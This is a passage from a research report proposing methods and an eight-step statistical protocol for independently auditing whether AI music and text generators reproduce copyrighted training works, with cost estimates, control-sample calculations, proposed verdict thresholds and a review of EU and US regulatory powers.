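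Their guarantee holds only if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that nothing but training would make the groups' scores differ. Their test on scientific papers comes close to meeting this condition, because the absent papers were held-out parts of the same dataset. Their test on books compares 105 classics published by 2021 with 60 books from 2023, the kind of date gap Zhang and colleagues warned about.

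Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly feed a model's output back into it and find that works from the training data change more slowly than others. Adding this signal improved detection in 118 of 122 combinations of test and model. But all those models had known training and test sets, so the false-positive rate for a commercial model is still unknown.

### Chance as a source of proof

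Randomness before training solves the problem. Suppose a news site writes 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the other 999 secret. After training, an auditor with access to the model's probabilities ranks all 1,000 by how predictable the model finds them. If the model never learned the published string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. With |X| candidate strings, the chance that it lands in the top k is at most

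k / |X|.

The hidden string therefore has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten by accident. Zhang and colleagues call this string a canary. It has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

A publisher can also mark ordinary text. The software that writes the text uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then chooses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, which researchers have detected when as little as 5% of the training text was marked. New prose is easier to mark this way than a finished song, because the writer would have to change the song's words and notes.

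Both methods prove that a model was trained on a work, not that it reproduces the work. A model could rank a canary first among 1,000 strings and still never output it. Developers in the main music and lyrics cases have already admitted training on the disputed works, so works withheld at random are more useful for auditing a claim of non-memorization.

Suppose a label offers a developer 200 new songs, and a coin toss or a shuffled list decides which 100 go into the training data. The other 100 are then ideal controls. If the finished model reproduces six of the 200 songs and all six come from the trained half, the probability of that happening by chance is

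(100/200) × (99/199) × … × (95/195) ≈ 1.4%.

This is the random split that Majhi and Bagchi's permutation test needs. The developer also has to withhold every cover and lyric page, which is feasible for new songs but nearly impossible for famous ones. It is too late to do this for models already on the market. New songs also have few copies online, so a model may memorize none of them and still reproduce old hits.

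### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find copies is to search for a model's outputs in its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo language models and lets anyone run this search with a free-standing tool. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

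The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. Take a training set that consists only of the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". The index lists every ending of that sentence in alphabetical order:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

If a model writes "on the roof", the phrase would belong between the third and fourth entries. One of those two entries must contain the longest match in the data, which here is "on the". The computer can find that position by repeatedly halving the list, so searching even trillions of entries takes few steps.

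OLMoTrace searches the training data for the longest verbatim match starting at each position in an answer, then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest words and caps their number at 5% of the answer's token count, or 23 matches for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then shows up to ten source documents for each match. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool's developers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output.

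Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a similar tool for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. They traced 200,000 outputs from three open models and counted those that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
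| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Most of the long matches produced without a prompt were licences, computer code and templates, so the 41.4% is not a rate of copied literature. The third row matters more to an auditor, because only 1.0% to 2.2% of those outputs continued the document that the prompt came from. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a tester who compared each output only with the prompt's source would have missed them. Barmina and colleagues present their method as a research measurement, not an audit standard.

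Preparing the largest index took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage. At an assumed five cents an hour, the processing would cost about $3,000 to $3,500, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. Yet *InfiniSearch* (2026) identifies only one public, searchable index of training data on this scale.

Exact search also misses altered copies. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the sources of longer pieces of code whose variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match. Changing a word in a lyric also breaks the match. To find altered copies of music, auditors could search the whole catalogue with a version-identification model, as musicDNA did for MixAudio.

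A company can offer such a search without handing over its data. The auditor submits an output and receives only the matching passages. A dishonest company could leave files out of the index, but the auditor can test for that by looking for long, distinctive passages that the model outputs but the index lacks. Such a passage means that either the index is incomplete or the system got the text from somewhere else.

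Some developers already test their own models. *Mimir* (2026) reports that prompts taken from training documents produced matches of at least 50 tokens for 0.00022% to 0.015% of the documents, depending on the data category. An outsider with a search tool could check whether those outputs also matched other documents.

### A protocol in eight steps

The following protocol is for a music generator. With a different match rule and different detectors, it would also work for text.

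1. *Fix the claim.* The developer states which works, prompts, system, match rule and copying rate the claim covers. It also deposits a cryptographic hash of the weights and filters, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. *Register the plan.* Before generating anything, the auditor lodges the match rule, detectors, sample sizes and calculations with a third party.
3. *Draw the works.* The auditor divides the works into three strata by fame, or by number of copies in the training data if the developer discloses it, and draws 60 at random from each.
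4. *Match the controls.* For each stratum, the auditor picks 60 songs that the model cannot have learned, similar to the test songs in genre, length and predictability.
5. *Generate equally.* The auditor makes 526 outputs for every test song and every control, with the same kind of prompt and the same settings, and keeps them all, including refusals.
6. *Score the outputs.* A recording fingerprint, a version-identification model and a melody comparison each pick out the closest output for every song, controls included. If the training data is searchable, they search all of it.
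7. *Have experts listen.* Three musicologists judge the selected pairs, together with a random share of the other outputs, without knowing which songs are controls.
8. *Publish everything.* The report gives the number of copies for each song, the upper limits, the error rates of the detectors and the panel, and any departure from the registered plan.

Companies update their models often, so a company may replace the tested version before the report appears. The hash identifies the version the result covers. If the company refuses to freeze a version, the auditor can alternate test songs and controls throughout the audit and repeat a fixed set of prompts on the first and last days. A marked change in the answers would suggest the system had changed. After an update, the auditor can retest the songs the model came closest to copying and add a fresh random sample.

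A developer who knew the 180 titles could block them. The auditor should draw the works after the developer has deposited the hash, using numbers that nobody could have known in advance, such as a later lottery result. The auditor should keep the list secret until all the outputs have been collected. The developer might still recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently, so the auditor should send some of the prompts through ordinary customer accounts for comparison.

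The controls are the hardest part to get right. Songs released after training differ in style from older ones, a weakness Zhang and colleagues found in membership tests. The difference matters less here because it might shift similarity scores slightly but would not make a model reproduce a whole verse. Some works have no good match. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another story. In such cases, the auditor has to use looser controls and report that.

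### The listening panel

Kim and colleagues' listening test is a useful model. Three listeners each heard 213 pairs in a different random order. All three disagreed with one another on only five pairs, which they settled by listening together. Their agreement on whether a pair was a memorization had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike those listeners, an audit panel should have no tie to either side and hear some of the outputs that no detector flagged.

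Famous test songs make it difficult to hide which songs are controls. A musicologist who recognises "Daddy Cool" knows that it isn't a control. The auditor can add decoys that pair the famous song with an output the model generated for a different song, so that recognising the original doesn't give away the right answer.

The panel should also hear planted copies. Session musicians could record new versions of some of the works, changing the key, tempo and instruments, and the auditor would mix these recordings with the outputs before the detectors score them. The share of planted copies that the detectors select and the panel recognises is an estimate of the audit's recall. The estimate may be too high if the musicians' versions are closer to the originals than a model's copies would be.

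For every pair the panel calls a copy, the musicologists should write down which passage the songs share and search earlier music for it before they learn whether the song was a control. This prevents the result from influencing filtration, the step where paid experts have the most room to favour their side.

Independence also depends on who pays. If the developer chooses the auditor and can stop publication, it can hire a lenient one or suppress a bad result. It would be better for developers to pay into a fund, an outside body to assign the auditor, and both sides to comment on the report without being able to change it. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice in AI auditing generally, between a few evaluators who work inside companies with extensive access and many independent ones with little. In an audit for copying, a small team could run the model inside the company while an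 outside panel listens to the outputs.

### What the audit would cost

The generation price below, $30 for 2,000 songs, comes from the Suno judgment. The listening costs assume that three experts each spend three minutes on a pair and earn $100 an hour.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for 180 test songs | 94,680 | $1,420 |
| Outputs for 180 controls | 94,680 | $1,420 |
| Listening to the detectors' selections | Up to 1,080 pairs | $16,200 |
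| Listening to a random share of other test-song outputs | 600 pairs | $9,000 |
| Listening to planted copies and decoys | 200 pairs | $3,000 |
| Total | | $31,040 |

Salaries, studio time and computing for the detectors would add to this, but cost is a weak reason for a large company to refuse. Listening accounts for about 90% of the listed total. Generation is cheap but would take nearly eight years on a single monthly subscription, so in practice the auditor needs either the company's cooperation or many accounts.

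As in the Suno case, 526 outputs give at least a 95% chance of seeing a copy if the model copies the song in at least one output out of 176. Suppose the audit finds none among the 60 songs in a stratum. The upper limit c on the share of songs that the model copies this often comes from

(1 − 0.95c)⁶⁰ = 0.05,

which gives c ≈ 5.1%. For this limit to hold in all three strata at once with 95% confidence, it has to rise to about 7%.

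How much imperfect recall raises the limit depends on how the detectors fail. If they miss one copy in five at random, they will often detect a later copy of the same song, so the limit rises only to 5.4%. If they miss every copy of one song in five, perhaps because they do not work on its style, the limit rises to 6.4%.

These limits are loose, since 5% of a stratum of 900,000 obscure songs is 45,000 songs. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would have to test 314 songs in that stratum, using 165,164 outputs. The random sample of other outputs is also a coarse check. If the panel hears 600 of them and finds no copies, up to 0.5% of the rest, or about 470 outputs, could still be copies.

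### How many controls are enough

With N controls, the smallest p-value a test song can get is 1/(N + 1), however closely the output matches. This seriously limits an auditor who tests many songs and wants to control the false-discovery rate. The next table applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to one stratum of 60 songs. The third column shows how many songs must score higher than every control before the procedure can flag any of them on those scores alone.

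| Controls | Smallest p-value | Songs that must beat every control | Control outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 60 | 9,994 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 20 | 31,560 |
| 180 | 0.0055 | 7 | 94,680 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 4 | 157,800 |
| 1,199 | 0.00083 | 1 | 630,674 |

With 60 controls, the procedure would flag nothing if the model had copied five of the 60 songs and the other 55 looked ordinary. Pooling the controls from all three strata gives 180, but pooling is valid only if famous and obscure songs get similar scores when the model has not copied them.

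The number of controls mattered less in Majhi and Bagchi's experiments on Stable Diffusion. Their audit certified 32 of 61 images with 61 controls, about 35 with 100, and 36 with 300. Adding controls changed little because the model had memorized more than half of the images, so plenty of them scored higher than every control. An audit of a model that copies only a few songs would depend much more on the number of controls.

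The panel's verdicts don't need this procedure, because a long and distinctive match can be convincing without a p-value. But even if the musicologists call none of the 180 controls a copy, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.7% per song, or about three false alarms among 180 test songs. A single verdict of copying therefore needs a second panel to confirm it.

### Proposed thresholds for a verdict

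The thresholds below are this report's own proposal, and no court or regulator has adopted them. They apply to claims of the form "in each stratum, no more than a stated share of the songs yield a copy within 526 outputs".

| Verdict | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Confirm, for the tested version, works and prompts only | In every stratum, the 95% upper limit is no higher than the stated share, and the audit finds at least 87 of 100 planted copies |
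| Qualify | The evidence meets neither the threshold for confirming nor the one for rejecting, or copies appear only with the filter off or with engineered prompts; the developer has to add the exception to the claim |
| Reject | In at least one stratum, the 95% lower limit is above the stated share; for a claim of "never", two panels independently confirm one copy |

If a search finds 87 of 100 planted copies, auditors can be 95% confident that it detects more than 80% of such copies. A panel should count a song as copied only if its members all agree and their search of earlier music finds no common source.

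Suppose a developer claims that no more than 10% of the songs in each stratum yield a copy. With 60 songs tested per stratum, the audit would confirm the claim if it found at most one copied song in every stratum and reject it if it found 11 or more in any stratum. Results in between would lead to a qualified claim. This middle range is wide because 60 is a small sample, and a developer who wants a more conclusive result can pay to have more songs tested.

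A developer who claimed "never" and passed the audit would have to replace the word with a number.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its code of practice gives songwriters or independent researchers a right to run such an audit. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. A music-only generator may not count as a general-purpose model, in which case even these duties would not apply.

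The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, prohibiting infringing uses in their terms, and providing a contact for complaints from rights holders. The chapter doesn't set a memorization test or a maximum copying rate, and it doesn't require companies to admit outside auditors. The code's safety chapter provides for outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but for dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, not for copying.

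Regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, obtain access to them where necessary and order corrections, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could have them run a protocol like the one above.

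The AI Office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the office, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider's copyright policy. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. Those staff also have to deal with risks more urgent than copying.

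In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Copied songs fall well outside that definition. Outsiders still get training data or usage logs mainly by suing, and courts usually order the company to disclose them only to the other side, under confidentiality rules. A songwriter who isn't suing can send prompts to the public service but has no right to see anything else.
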